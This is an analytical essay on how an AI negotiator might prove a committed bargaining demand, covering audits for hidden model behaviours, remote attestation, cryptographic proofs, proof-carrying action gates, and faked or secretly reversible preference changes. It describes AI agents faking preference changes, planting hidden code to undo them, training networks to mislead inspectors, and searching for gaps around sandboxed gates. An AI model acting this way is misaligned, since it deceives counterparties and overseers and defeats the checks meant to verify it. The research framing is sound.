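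An undetected exception matters most when the prover's side knows about it and could use it to save the deal after a low offer, like the release code in FlagFloor. If such an exception exists, an opponent who concedes gives up $30 unnecessarily. But if the network would accept $50 only in response to some obscure phrase that nobody knows, the opponent can't use the phrase and should still concede.

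Suppose the opponent has settled every other doubt and thinks there is an even chance that the network has an exception of this kind. If its inspector would find the exception with probability d and never raises a false alarm, a clean inspection raises the opponent's confidence that there is no exception to 1/(2 − d). At the 51.3% success rate on the easiest AuditBench models, that confidence rises to 67% and the opponent concedes. At the 22.2% rate on the hardest, it rises to only 56%, so the opponent offers $50. For the opponent to concede, the inspector must be able to find at least a third of such exceptions. The benchmark figures probably overstate how well the inspector would do, because a classifier that was given the right answer picked it out from the investigator's ten guesses. A real opponent would have to work out which of ten suspicions was correct.

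### When the prover arranges the inspection

A prover with a genuine demand wants the inspector to find it, so it could help by supplying an earlier version of the network for comparison. According to AuditBench, Minder and colleagues found that an AI investigator could infer the subject of a model's recent training much more accurately by comparing activations from before and after the training than by questioning the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. They barred their auditors from identifying the original model behind each one, because the auditors could then have compared the two. In the $100 split, a comparison could show that the prover had recently trained its network on bargaining, but not whether the training had made it firm.

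Auditors do well when a model makes no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a human and an automated investigator identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal anything, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. A really firm network would be as open about its demand, but so would a network that the prover had trained to look firm, and the opponent has to tell the two apart.

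Training can also change what an inspector sees inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in its activations even when nobody interrupted, and its behaviour improved. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so in this case the words reflected a real change. But a developer had put them there by training the model on what to say, so an opponent that finds "refuse" in a network's activations should ask how it got there.

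The opponent is best protected if it chooses its own tests and keeps them secret until the prover has committed to its final weights. It should also check any internal evidence against behaviour. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an automated investigator used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is useful but incomplete evidence today, because models can act on considerations they never write down.

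### How far inspection supports each claim

Measured against the five claims that a complete proof must establish, inspection is mainly evidence for the one about which offers the network accepts.

| Claim | What inspection can show | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected system will do the bargaining | Nothing, since an unused copy looks the same | None |
| It will accept $80 | How it answers the exact offer that the opponent would make | Strong |
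| It will refuse anything worth less | How it answers the offers tested, and whether it represents a matching preference | Moderate for similar offers, weak for others |
| Nobody else can settle for less | Whether the network would give way if its owner told it to | Weak |
| The refusal will last | Whether the current weights produce it | Weak |
| The opponent learns this in time | Nothing | None |

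The table splits the claim about offers in two because it is much easier to establish that the AI would accept $80 than that it would refuse less. The opponent knows in advance how it would word an $80 offer, so it can test that exact wording on its copy, but it can't test every way of offering less.

Inspecting a network reveals little about how long the demand will last, because a small amount of training can change the network. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained in some of their planted behaviours with a single pass through 6,000 conversations. An owner who can still retrain the network could presumably remove a demand about as easily.

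Inspection is more useful when combined with readable lines of code that could decide how to respond to every cash offer before OpaqueSearch begins. The opponent can then narrow the inspection to whether the network prefers $50 to nothing. If it does, the opponent has reason to look for proposals that those lines don't cover.

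## Proof by attested hardware and cryptography

An opponent that has read the prover's program or inspected its network may still not know whether that is the software that will answer its offers. It can find out through remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report identifying the software it is running. The opponent can check this report from anywhere.

### How remote attestation works

Some processors can create a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the operating system and the machine's administrators can't read or alter. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six such platforms. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics chip that runs a large neural network.

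Attestation of the prover's bargaining software would go roughly like this:

1. The prover loads the software into the protected area, and the chip computes a measurement of it. The measurement is a hash, a short string that depends on the software's exact contents. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make different software with the same one.
2. The opponent sends a random number that it has never used before.
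3. The chip produces a report containing the measurement, the random number and details such as the version of its own firmware. It signs the report with a key that should never leave the chip.
4. The opponent checks the signature. The chip's maker holds a root key and has used it, usually through intermediate keys, to certify the key inside each genuine chip. Anyone who has the public half of the root key can follow the certificates from the maker to the report.
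5. The opponent compares the measurement with the hash of the software it inspected. It also looks for its random number, because without that check the prover could send an old report.

If every step succeeds, a genuine chip was running exactly that software when it signed the report. The prover could still be running other software elsewhere. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that anyone can copy a model's weights and run many instances at once, so nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without binding it to hardware. To address this, the attested software usually creates a signing key inside the protected area and includes the public half in the report. It then signs all its answers with the private half, so the opponent can tell them apart from any other copy's.

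Signed answers aren't quite enough in the $100 split, because an opponent would deal with an unattested copy that accepted $50. The attested copy's acceptance must be the only one that counts, and that depends on who controls the money as well as on the chip.

### Measuring a whole agent

The same network might refuse $50 under one prompt but accept it under another that tells it to close every deal. An opponent therefore needs to know the agent's prompt as well as its weights. It also needs to know the agent's adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular job) and its tools (the outside services it can use).

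Bodea, Misono and colleagues built a system called Omega that measures these parts together (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). Attesting an ordinary protected virtual machine measures only the whole machine image, which reveals little about which supplier's model or adapter is running inside. Omega treats each part as untrusted until it is measured, then combines the measurements into a single identity for the agent, so the identity would change if the prover swapped one adapter for another.

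Omega runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100, because protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed once they reached the graphics chip. Within the protected machine, the software that takes the measurements runs at a higher privilege level than the agents, so a compromised agent can't tamper with it. Bodea and colleagues found that starting a separate protected machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega measures the shared platform once, then only the parts that change. Omega also keeps a tamper-evident log that links each output to the agent's identity, its input and the policy in force.

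In bargaining, a new tool may give an agent a new way to settle. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can acquire tools while its credentials remain valid, because its program hasn't changed. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the complete tool list in the agent's certificate and denying access whenever the current list gives a different hash. For closed-source tools, however, the hash covers only the public description, such as the name, version and interface. A supplier could therefore rewrite a messaging tool to forward low offers to the prover's owner without changing the hash.

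### What a measurement cannot show

Attestation identifies the software that is running but provides no evidence about that software's preferences. Forough and colleagues write that attestation can't establish that a model's goals are "correct, benign, or aligned with human intent." Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point that current credentials, such as tokens and certificates, establish which agent is acting but not what it is about to do.

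In the $100 split, a matching measurement lets the opponent apply everything it knows about the inspected software to the running software. If it has proved that FixedFloor refuses $50, it knows that the running system will refuse $50. If it has only seen OpaqueSearch refuse 3,000 test offers, it knows that the running system is the one that refused them. If it has never examined the software, it learns only that unexamined software is running.

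Attestation doesn't detect hidden exceptions. Forough and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor planted before the chip measures it will attest correctly and then run exactly as measured, including the backdoor. Attestation doesn't protect an agent from persuasion either. An offer reaches the agent as ordinary input, so any message that would persuade the inspected network to accept $50 would also persuade the attested one.

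Any doubt about the attestation reduces the opponent's confidence further. At the detection rate for the easiest AuditBench models, a clean inspection left the opponent 67% confident that the network had no exception, which was just enough for it to concede. If the opponent is only 85% sure that the attestation report is genuine, and assumes that a prover with a false report would accept $50, its confidence drops to 57% and it offers $50.

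Attestation makes it easier for a prover to keep its weights private. An evaluator that both sides trust could inspect the network and publish its findings along with a hash of the weights. The opponent would then only have to check that the attested hash matches the published one, and would not need a copy of the network, which it could search for weaknesses.

### Proving what a model computed

Cryptography can link an inspected model to its answers without relying on any chip maker. The prover first publishes a commitment to its model, such as the hash h of its weights. When it receives an input x, it runs the model, returns the output y, and attaches a short proof of this statement:

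There are weights w with hash h such that running the model with w on x gives y.

The opponent can check the proof without running the model, and some proof systems also keep the weights secret. Zhou considers a proof that covers the model's entire computation the strongest guarantee available without special hardware. Zhou mentions in passing that generating one takes about 120 seconds per interaction, but this figure is a rough guide at best because the time depends heavily on the model's size.

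The opponent wants to know what the prover would do with any possible offer, but each proof takes two minutes and covers only one input. Proving the model's response to every whole-dollar offer below $80 would take 80 proofs, or 2 hours and 40 minutes. Proving its response to every offer in cents would take 8,000 proofs, or about 11 days. Even then, the proofs would cover only cash offers in one wording. The opponent needs a proof that the model refuses every x worth less than $80, and there is no short way to prove that about a network like OpaqueSearch.

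A prover could also choose which computation to prove. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a $50 offer only one time in ten will refuse after about ten attempts on average. The prover could run it until it refused, then prove that run and discard the others. To prevent this, both sides have to fix the random numbers in advance. The proof also has to cover the model's complete input, because a proof of how the model answers a $50 offer means little if the model is also told to be flexible in the actual negotiation.

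Most importantly, a proof that one model refused $50 doesn't stop the prover from accepting $50 through another program. Zhou makes a related criticism of BAID, a system that uses such proofs to tie an agent's identity to its code. The agent can acquire new tools without changing its code, and the proofs don't cover those tools.

A less demanding method is to record the model's inputs and outputs and have a verifier run the declared model again. This works only if the model gives nearly the same output each time. Zhou compared nine models on a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the characters in repeated outputs matched. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. If n randomly chosen replays all match, the verifier can be 99% confident that a substituted model would give non-matching outputs on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of similar prompts. This limit is 8.8% for 50 replays and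 0.9% for 500. A prover cheating in the $100 split needs a substitute that differs on only one prompt, the $50 offer, so random replays are a poor defence unless they include that prompt.

Proofs about certificates are much faster than proofs about models. Using the BBS+ signature scheme, Zhou found that proving a signed certificate meets a condition, without revealing the rest of it, took about 15 milliseconds, and checking the proof took about 14. An evaluator could sign a certificate recording v, the value the prover places on no deal. The prover could then prove that v is above 0.9 without revealing the exact figure. The opponent would still have to trust that the evaluator measured v correctly.

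### Attesting a gate instead of the model

Attestation is most informative when the software is simple enough to understand completely. An AI could attest only a small program that controls what its network can do, without explaining the network itself. Rivals could then rely on proof that the AI is constrained instead of proof that its preferences have changed.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) give a detailed design for such a gate in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which applies proof-carrying code to individual actions. An AI agent runs inside an isolated environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by calling tools, such as one that books a hotel. With each call, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action respects a contract. The Airlock determines what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

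In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating on record, so the agent can't prove that the booking complies, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then requests a rating, which comes back as 5. It can't get a different rating by asking again, because the Airlock returns the recorded one. Later, an email tricks the agent into trying to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the trick to reject these calls.

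To state what the agent must prove, let C(s) mean that the state of affairs s complies with the contract. Each tool has a model listing every state s′ that could arise while it runs, whatever outside services do in response. Before using a tool, the agent has to prove that

for every compliant state s that fits what the agent can see, and every s′ that the tool could produce from s, C(s′) holds.

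The agent must also prove that the model covers the call, since otherwise the statement could be true merely because the model listed no outcomes. The world keeps changing while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must allow for a set number of automatic steps that the Airlock may take in the meantime.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses then hold from its start until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests, including malicious ones. If the agent proves that it has finished the job, the Airlock can release its payment without asking the client again. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins to settle or terminate it by then. They have machine-checked proofs in Lean, which make a slip in the reasoning unlikely but don't establish that the assumptions hold for any real machine. The paper leaves measuring whether agents can find the proofs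 quickly enough to be useful to future work.

### A gate that blocks any deal under $80

The travel contract binds an agent to terms both parties want. In the $100 split, the opponent would never sign a contract guaranteeing the prover $80. But Ciliberto and colleagues also allow an owner to bind its own agent, so the prover's side could set up the contract alone and invite the opponent to verify by attestation that the Airlock is running it.

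The contract needs one main clause, requiring that the prover's share be at least $80 if a deal has closed. The tool for accepting an offer of x dollars can either leave the deal open or close it with the prover receiving x. The agent can accept $80 because it can easily prove that 80 is at least 80. Accepting $50 would require a proof that 50 is at least 80. No valid proof of that exists, so the agent can't accept $50 even if it wants to.

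Lotteries are much less of a problem for this gate than for an agent with new preferences. If the opponent offers a 10% chance of $80, one possible result is a closed deal that gives the prover nothing. The agent has to prove that every possible result complies, so the gate rejects the lottery, as it would a 99% chance of $80. The prover therefore doesn't have to show how highly it values no deal. The drawback is that two AIs behind such gates, each demanding $80, couldn't toss a coin to escape a deadlock.

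The guarantee depends on seven assumptions, which the table restates for the $100 split.

| Assumption | What it means here |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | No faulty proof can let a $50 deal through |
| The tool models include everything the tools can do | A call to accept $80 can't close the deal at $50 |
| The contract starts out compliant, and the Airlock's automatic steps keep it so | No deal for less can close while the agent is thinking |
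| The Airlock runs as specified | Nobody can change the offer after the check and before the call |
| The Airlock's records match the world | A recorded payment of $80 is a real payment of $80 |
| The clauses provide the protection that the parties want | A deal for $80 with $30 due back later doesn't count as $80 |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | It can't agree to $50 by email |

Attestation mainly helps verify the claim that the Airlock runs as specified. The opponent has to judge most of the other claims by reading the contract, the tool models and the surrounding arrangements. It is particularly hard to judge whether the clauses give enough protection. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. In the $100 split, a creative opponent would look for the same kind of gap.

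For plain cash offers, running FixedFloor in a protected area would achieve the same thing much more simply. A gate that checks proofs is more useful when a deal is hard to value, such as one that pays in instalments over ten years with variable fees. The agent then has to find a proof that the deal is worth at least $80 in every case, and the gate only has to check it.

The guarantee covers only what the gate will block, so a gate that rejected every call would satisfy it. An opponent deciding whether to concede also needs to know that an $80 offer will succeed. The prover could arrange this by having the Airlock itself close the deal whenever an offer of $80 in cash arrives. The guarantee also ends when the contract closes. If the contract expires on Friday but the $100 is available until Monday, the opponent can wait for the weekend and offer $50.

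### Could the agent settle by another route?

An agent that still prefers $50 to nothing has a reason to look for a way around the gate. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore isolate the agent in a sandbox that has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords, and no network connection, except perhaps to the service that runs its model.

Isolation doesn't restrict the prover's owner, who could telephone the opponent and agree to $50. The gate therefore has to control the money as well as the agent, which Ciliberto and colleagues call custody. In their payment example, the Airlock alone holds the credentials for an account, and the payment company accepts no instructions without them. For the $100 split, whoever holds the money would have to refuse to release it without a signature from a key that exists only inside the gate. The owner could still agree to $50 by telephone, but the agreement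 would have no effect.

There can't be a spare copy of that key, because whoever had the spare could settle for less. So if the machine breaks down, the deal is lost. Forough and colleagues stress that protected hardware doesn't guarantee availability, since whoever runs the machine can deny it resources or shut it off. An opponent can accept that if a shutdown leaves nobody able to collect the $100. But if the power to consent returns to the owner when the machine stops, the owner can settle for $50 by shutting it off.

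Whoever holds the money might also agree to change the rule. After a refused offer of $50, both the owner and the opponent would like the holder to ignore the missing signature, and the holder may see no reason not to. So the opponent has to find the holder's rule as credible as the gate.

If the holder is that reliable, it could apply a simpler rule and pay out only when the prover gets at least $80. The opponent would then need no evidence about the AI. An attested gate is more useful when no such holder is available, or when deals are too complicated for a holder to assess.

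### Is a change of preferences still needed?

With a perfect gate, the prover could get its $80 without changing its preferences. It would keep its final goals, which it has good reason to protect, and the constraint would apply only to one deal and end on a known date. The opponent would only need to know that an offer of $50 can't succeed, so it wouldn't have to interpret a neural network.

Real gates may have gaps, however, and the agent's preferences determine whether it will look for them. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a 50% chance that the gate has a gap the agent could use. If it believes the agent still has its old preferences, it expects a $50 offer to succeed half the time, so it makes that offer. Now suppose an inspection persuades it that there is a 30% chance that the agent's preferences have really changed, and that a changed agent would refuse $50 even without the gate.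 A $50 offer then succeeds only if the gate has a gap and the agent is unchanged, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The opponent is 65% confident that $50 would fail, so it concedes. Neither the gate nor the inspection would have been enough alone. (The calculation assumes that the two doubts are independent.)

An agent's preferences also affect whether it will defend the gate. Once the opponent has offered $50, it wants the gate to fail as much as an unchanged prover does, so nobody directly involved has a reason to keep it closed. A changed agent might even report a flaw that would let a bad deal through.

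A gate can't replace changed preferences when the other side responds to the preferences themselves, as in Miller and colleagues' story of the villain with a scanner. A gate is also less suitable for long relationships. A bargainer can write a clause about $80, but a partner that wants an AI to stay loyal in unforeseen situations can't reduce loyalty to a list of forbidden tool calls.

### When the prover owns the machine

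Protected hardware mostly serves customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want to have to trust it. The customer wants the protection to work, and a large cloud company has a reputation to lose. In bargaining, the prover may own the machine and gain from a false report. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check what is running, not who is running it. That is reasonable only if the host can't defeat the attestation.

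A host with physical access to a server can sometimes get a compromised system to pass attestation. Academic researchers demonstrated this on some widely used Intel and AMD platforms in attacks published in 2025 under the names Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. They said the equipment cost between about $50 and just under $1,000. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Designers of agent systems usually exclude them too. Bodea and colleagues say that Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks, and Forough and colleagues treat invasive ones as a remaining risk.

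A prover has more reason to fake a proof when the stake is larger. A successful fake raises the prover's share from $50 to $80, a gain of 30% of the total. If equipment were the only cost, a $1,000 attack would pay for itself in a single negotiation over about $3,300 or more, and a $50 attack in one over about $170 or more. Skilled labour would add to the cost, but the expense would be negligible for rivals dividing a market worth millions.

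The same weakness can also hurt an honest prover. Suppose it really has put itself behind a gate, but it owns the machine and still has its old preferences. If the opponent offers half of a large stake, the prover gains that half by breaking into its own hardware. An attack that costs $1,000 is worth making for any stake over $2,000. An opponent that foresees this will offer half, even though the attestation report is genuine.

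Rivals may also distrust the chip maker. A maker that sides with the prover or answers to the prover's government could certify a key that has never been inside a protected chip, and reports signed with that key would pass every check. The opponent could insist on a chip from a maker it trusts, but the prover might then worry that this maker would help the opponent forge its consent to $50.

The two sides could reduce this problem by running the same gate on two chips from different makers and releasing the money only if both gates sign. The opponent can believe in the $80 limit if it trusts either maker, because one uncompromised gate is enough to block a lower offer. The prover is safe from forged consent for the same reason. This is practical for a program as small as FixedFloor, but much more expensive for a large network. The two sides could still work together to break both gates after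 a refused offer, so neither should have physical access to the machines.

That leaves a neutral host, which both sides would have to trust not to sell access. The host gets nothing from the $100 if the talks fail, so after a refused offer of $50, either side could offer it a few dollars to open the gate. Schelling's buyer faced the same danger from the third party to his bet, and Schelling's suggestion of betting with many people at once applies here too. If five independent hosts each ran a copy of the gate and all five had to sign, an opponent that wanted a $50 deal would have to bribe all five. A host might also refuse the job. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that credible commitments can make threats more credible, and suggest that some contracts should require additional approval or disclosure before an Airlock will run them.

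## Faked and temporary changes

An agent would rather fake a firm demand than adopt one, so its opponents will want evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many kinds of AGI, whatever their final goals, to put effort into making their changes credible. Opponents have to guard against counterfeit proof, meaning evidence of a preference change that never took place.

### Fake source code

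In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, an internet forum discussion, one participant argues that an agent can't prove its goals by sending its source code, because "any source code could be faked." On this view, the problem gets worse as agents become more advanced.

The participant is right about a file sent on its own, since a prover could send the opponent FixedFloor and then bargain with a different program. But the prover can't make FixedFloor itself accept $50. To cheat, it would have to fake the link between the file and the machine that answers the offers, and remote attestation checks that link.

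A reply in the same discussion points out that nobody can give an agent false code for a program that the agent builds itself. Another comment extends this idea to two AIs, which could build a joint successor in a place they both monitor, gradually move their resources to it, and then shut down. The weak point is the shutdown, since either AI could cheat by staying on. In the $100 split, the two sides could similarly build the prover's bargaining program together, with the opponent watching as each line is added. But the two AIs in the discussion both gain from merging, whereas this opponent would be helping to build a program that costs it $30.

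An AI that can prove its rationality can't necessarily fake the proof, although a later comment claims it could. A mathematician who can prove difficult theorems can't prove false ones, and having one genuine signature from a chip doesn't help a prover forge another. The comment's claim is more plausible for a trained network, because the prover can shape what an inspector will find in it. One participant adds, from experience in business, that almost every deal includes some cheating and that the method is new each time. If so, a test that catches most known fakes may do much worse against the next one.

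### When a fake pays better than a real change

Suppose the opponent tests every agent that claims to have changed. Agents that have really changed always pass, and agents that are faking fail with probability d. The opponent offers $50 to any agent that fails. If an agent passes, the opponent concedes with probability r.

An agent that has really changed earns $80 if the opponent concedes and nothing otherwise, for an average of 80r. A fake can always get $50, and it earns another $30 if it passes and the opponent concedes. Its average is therefore 50 + 30r(1 − d). The real change is at least as good as the fake when

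80r ≥ 50 + 30r(1 − d), which means r ≥ 50/(50 + 30d).

If the test never catches a fake, r must be 1, so the opponent must concede every time. If the test catches half of all fakes, r must be at least about 0.77. Even if the test catches every fake, r must be at least 0.625, because a changed agent still risks the $50 that an ordinary agent could have had.

These figures are for a test that never fails an agent that has really changed. If the test wrongly fails one real change in ten and catches half of all fakes, r must be at least 0.88. If it wrongly fails more than about 19% of real changes, faking is better than really changing, even when the opponent concedes to everyone who passes.

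An ordinary agent also has nothing to lose by trying to fake the change. If it fails the test, it gets the same $50 as an agent that made no claim. So every ordinary agent that cares only about money will try, unless faking is expensive or the opponent can punish it.

Faking might be expensive because an agent's behaviour reveals what it wants. Miller and colleagues note that an AGI could try to mislead observers by acting against its own interests, but that it would lose out by doing so. A fake that costs k dollars is worth trying only when 30r(1 − d) is greater than k. If the test catches half of all fakes (d = 0.5) and the opponent always concedes to a pass (r = 1), a cost of $15 removes the gain. A proof can therefore be useful even if a determined prover could fake it, as long as the fake would cost more than it is likely to bring in.

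The opponent could punish faking by requiring a deposit that an agent forfeits if it fails the test. If the test catches half of all fakes, a $30 deposit is enough to make faking pointless. If it catches only one in ten, the deposit has to be $270, far more than the whole prize. Agents that have really changed would also hesitate to put up that much money if the test ever failed them by mistake.

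### What a passed test is worth to the opponent

The opponent needs to know how many of the agents claiming to have changed are fakes. If their share is f, the probability that an agent that passes has really changed is

(1 − f) / (1 − f + f(1 − d)).

The opponent concedes if this is above 0.6, which works out as f < 0.4/(1 − 0.6d).

| Chance that the test catches a fake (d) | A real change is as good as a fake if the opponent concedes to a pass at least | The opponent concedes to a pass if fakes are under |
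|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of the time | 40% of claimants |
| 0.25 | 87% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 87% |

A proof that anyone can fake without risk, as in the top row, eventually persuades nobody. If the opponent ever resists an agent that passes, faking is better for the agent than changing. Agents therefore fake, the share of fakers among the claimants rises above 40%, and the opponent starts to offer everyone $50. The proof then has no effect on the offer, and any agent that really changed gets nothing. The arrangement could last only if the opponent conceded every time, and even then a real change would be no better than a fake.

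A test that catches half of all fakes can lead to either of two stable outcomes. If opponents concede more than 77% of the time to agents that pass, agents do better by really changing their preferences. Fakes become rare, so opponents are right to concede. If opponents concede less often, agents do better by faking. Fakes soon make up more than 57% of claimants, and opponents stop conceding. At the tipping point, agents average about $61.50 and opponents about $28.60, and one negotiation in ten ends without a deal. But any small change in either side's behaviour would push them towards one of the stable outcomes.

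The better outcome for provers also depends on the opponent continuing to test. If testing takes resources, the opponent will be tempted to stop once nearly every claimant is genuine, and faking then becomes safe again. The same problem arises with simulations that take resources to run.

### Frank's blush

The economist Robert Frank studied a similar problem in people. A person with a conscience keeps a promise even when cheating would benefit them, but their conscience attracts partners only if those partners can recognise it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) saw a great advantage in being known as someone who blushes when lying, in situations that require trust. Blushes, facial expressions and tones of voice are partly involuntary, so a dishonest person finds it hard to copy an honest one exactly.

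*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a Japanese-language review of Frank's paper, works through the model with numbers. People pair up for a joint venture in which nobody can punish cheating. Two honest partners get 3 units each, and two cheats get 2 each. If a cheat is paired with an honest partner, the cheat gets 4 and the partner gets 1. Anyone can instead choose a safer venture that needs no trust and yields 2 units.

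Each person gives off a signal, which is higher on average for honest people. The signal would be useless if cheats could copy it perfectly. If it were never wrong, honest people would work only with one another and earn 3 while cheats earned 2, so honesty would take over the population. The review's example uses a signal with some error, which ranges from 0 to 4 for dishonest people and from 1 to 5 for honest people, with most of each group near the middle of its range.

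If a proportion h of the population is honest, the probability that someone with signal S is honest is

h·f_H(S) / (h·f_H(S) + (1 − h)·f_D(S)),

where f_H(S) and f_D(S) measure how common that signal is among honest and dishonest people. A signal of 3 implies a 44% chance of honesty if 30% of the population is honest, and an 81% chance if 70% is.

When honest people are very rare, only those with signals above 4 can be sure of one another. About 14% of honest people have such signals and earn 3, and the rest choose the safe venture and earn 2. Honest people therefore average 2.14, which is more than the cheats' 2, so honesty spreads. When almost everyone is honest, people trust anyone with a signal above 1. About 86% of cheats have one, and cheats average about 3.7 against the honest people's 3, so cheating spreads. The population therefore settles into a mixture of honest people and cheats.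 Frank compared this to the monarch butterfly, which stores poison and has wing markings that warn predators off. In the classic account, the viceroy butterfly copies the markings without the poison, and both species survive.

Frank's result is less encouraging for an agent with a firm demand. An honest person whom nobody recognises can still choose the safe venture and lose nothing, but an agent whose firm demand goes unrecognised refuses the $50 it is offered and gets nothing. If only 14% of changed agents could prove their change beyond doubt, and opponents offered $50 to the rest, changed agents would get about $11 on average. So a small group of them couldn't grow as Frank's honest minority does.

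The model also relies on signs that people can't fully control, such as blushing. The closest equivalent in an AI may be its network's internal activations, but a prover that can retrain the network can change those too. How reliable such signs remain may depend on how much effort each side puts into detecting or faking them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between the ability to detect others' dispositions and the ability to mislead, which could end in a standoff or in an advantage for one side. It cites a later argument by Frank that people will scrutinise one another more closely when meeting a cheat would do them more harm, and suggests that the effort put into deception should likewise grow with the gains from cheating. In the $100 split, a successful fake transfers $30 from the opponent to the prover, so both sides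 have the same amount at stake.

### An experiment on lying about delegation

People make false claims of this general kind when nobody can check them. In *Lying about delegation*, Sutan and Vranceanu (2016) studied an ultimatum game in which a proposer could pretend somebody else had chosen the offer. The 255 participants, students at a French business school, played nine rounds in changing groups of three. Each group had 200 points to divide among a proposer, a responder and a delegate.

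The proposer had three options in the main version of the game:

- Make the offer openly, which gave the proposer 120 points and the responder 80.
- Let the delegate choose between giving the responder 30 points and giving 80. The proposer then got 140 or 100, and the delegate got 30 or 20.
- Falsely claim that the delegate had chosen. The proposer then kept 160, the responder got 30, and the delegate got 10 for playing along.

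The responder saw only the offer and the claim about who had made it, and could accept or reject. If the responder rejected the offer, everyone got nothing. A responder who was offered 30 points and told that the delegate had decided could not tell whether this was true. In another version, the delegate could refuse to join in the lie, and the proposer then had to make the open offer of 80.

| | Delegate could not refuse | Delegate could refuse |
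|---|---|---|
| Proposers who chose to lie | 43% | 53% |
| Delegates who refused to take part | – | 19% |
| Responders who accepted a low offer after a lie | 72% | 83% |
| Average points for a lying proposer | 115 | 130 |
| Average points for a proposer who made the offer openly | 114 | 120 |

When nobody could send messages, responders accepted 66% of low offers. Sutan and Vranceanu found no statistically significant difference between this and the 72% in the first version with lying, where delegates couldn't refuse. When delegates could refuse, acceptance rose significantly, to well over 80%. Sutan and Vranceanu suggest that responders accepted more often because they hoped that someone along the way had been honest. But each student played each role three times, so the observations weren't independent, and Sutan and Vranceanu call their significance tests "a very rough check."

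Most of the claims attached to low offers were false. About 22% were true when delegates couldn't refuse, and about 32% when they could. Responders accepted most of the offers anyway, but this doesn't show that they believed the claims, since a responder who cares only about money should take 30 points rather than nothing, whoever chose the offer. The opponent in the $100 split loses $30 by conceding to an agent that hasn't changed, so it has much more reason to care whether the claim is true.

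The lying rates may also overstate how comfortable proposers were with lying. A proposer who wanted to give the responder only 30 points had to lie to do it, so some may have lied because they wanted the money. Even so, 37% of proposers in the first version and 22% in the second made the open offer.

Even an unchecked claim can be weak evidence if some senders refuse to lie. Sutan and Vranceanu cite a result by Crawford and Sobel that free, unverifiable messages between people with opposed interests carry no information, but that result assumes senders lose nothing by lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2016) combined data from 90 experiments and found that people lie surprisingly little.

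An AI might not share people's reluctance to lie, but even human levels of honesty wouldn't help the opponent much. Suppose 10% of agents have really changed, and half of the others pretend to have changed. The opponent should concede to an agent that passes its test only if the test catches more than 85% of fakes. If all the others pretend, the threshold is about 93%.

The delegates who refused may be more useful as a safeguard. Faking a proof could require help from engineers, evaluators or chip makers. If each helper independently had a 19% chance of refusing, a fake that needed five helpers would fail about two times in three. This protection disappears if the prover can use copies of itself in place of those helpers.

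### Changes that do not last

An agent could also pass every test honestly and change back later. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could really change its utility function but hide something like a computer virus near its code to restore the old function after some time. This would have to happen against the agent's will, because by then it would want to keep its new preferences.

An inspector who examined such an agent's preferences would find that its firm demand was genuine. The agent might not know about the mechanism either. In the paper's opening story, an AGI that has come to care about people searches itself for a hidden way back to its old goals. It remembers not being intelligent enough to build one, but realises that its former self could have given it false memories. It briefly considers destroying itself to be safe, then decides that the risk is too low to justify it.

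In the $100 split, secretly reversing the change just before the deadline would be as good for the prover as a successful fake. It would get $80 if the opponent had conceded, and it could take $50 if that offer was still open. So by its old preferences, the prover is better off with a real change that it can secretly undo than with one it can't, as long as the opponent doesn't find out. An opponent that understands this has reason to doubt even a change it has seen for itself.

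The prover's owner could reverse the change without any secret mechanism. Suppose a company trains its AI to refuse anything under $80 because it wants more money. If the opponent offers only $50, the company gets nothing unless it retrains the AI to accept. So the company has the most reason to undo the change just when the demand is supposed to hold. It may also have kept a copy of the old network, which it could restore without any retraining. Inspection can't rule out such a copy, so the prover would again have to ensure that no other copy could close the deal.

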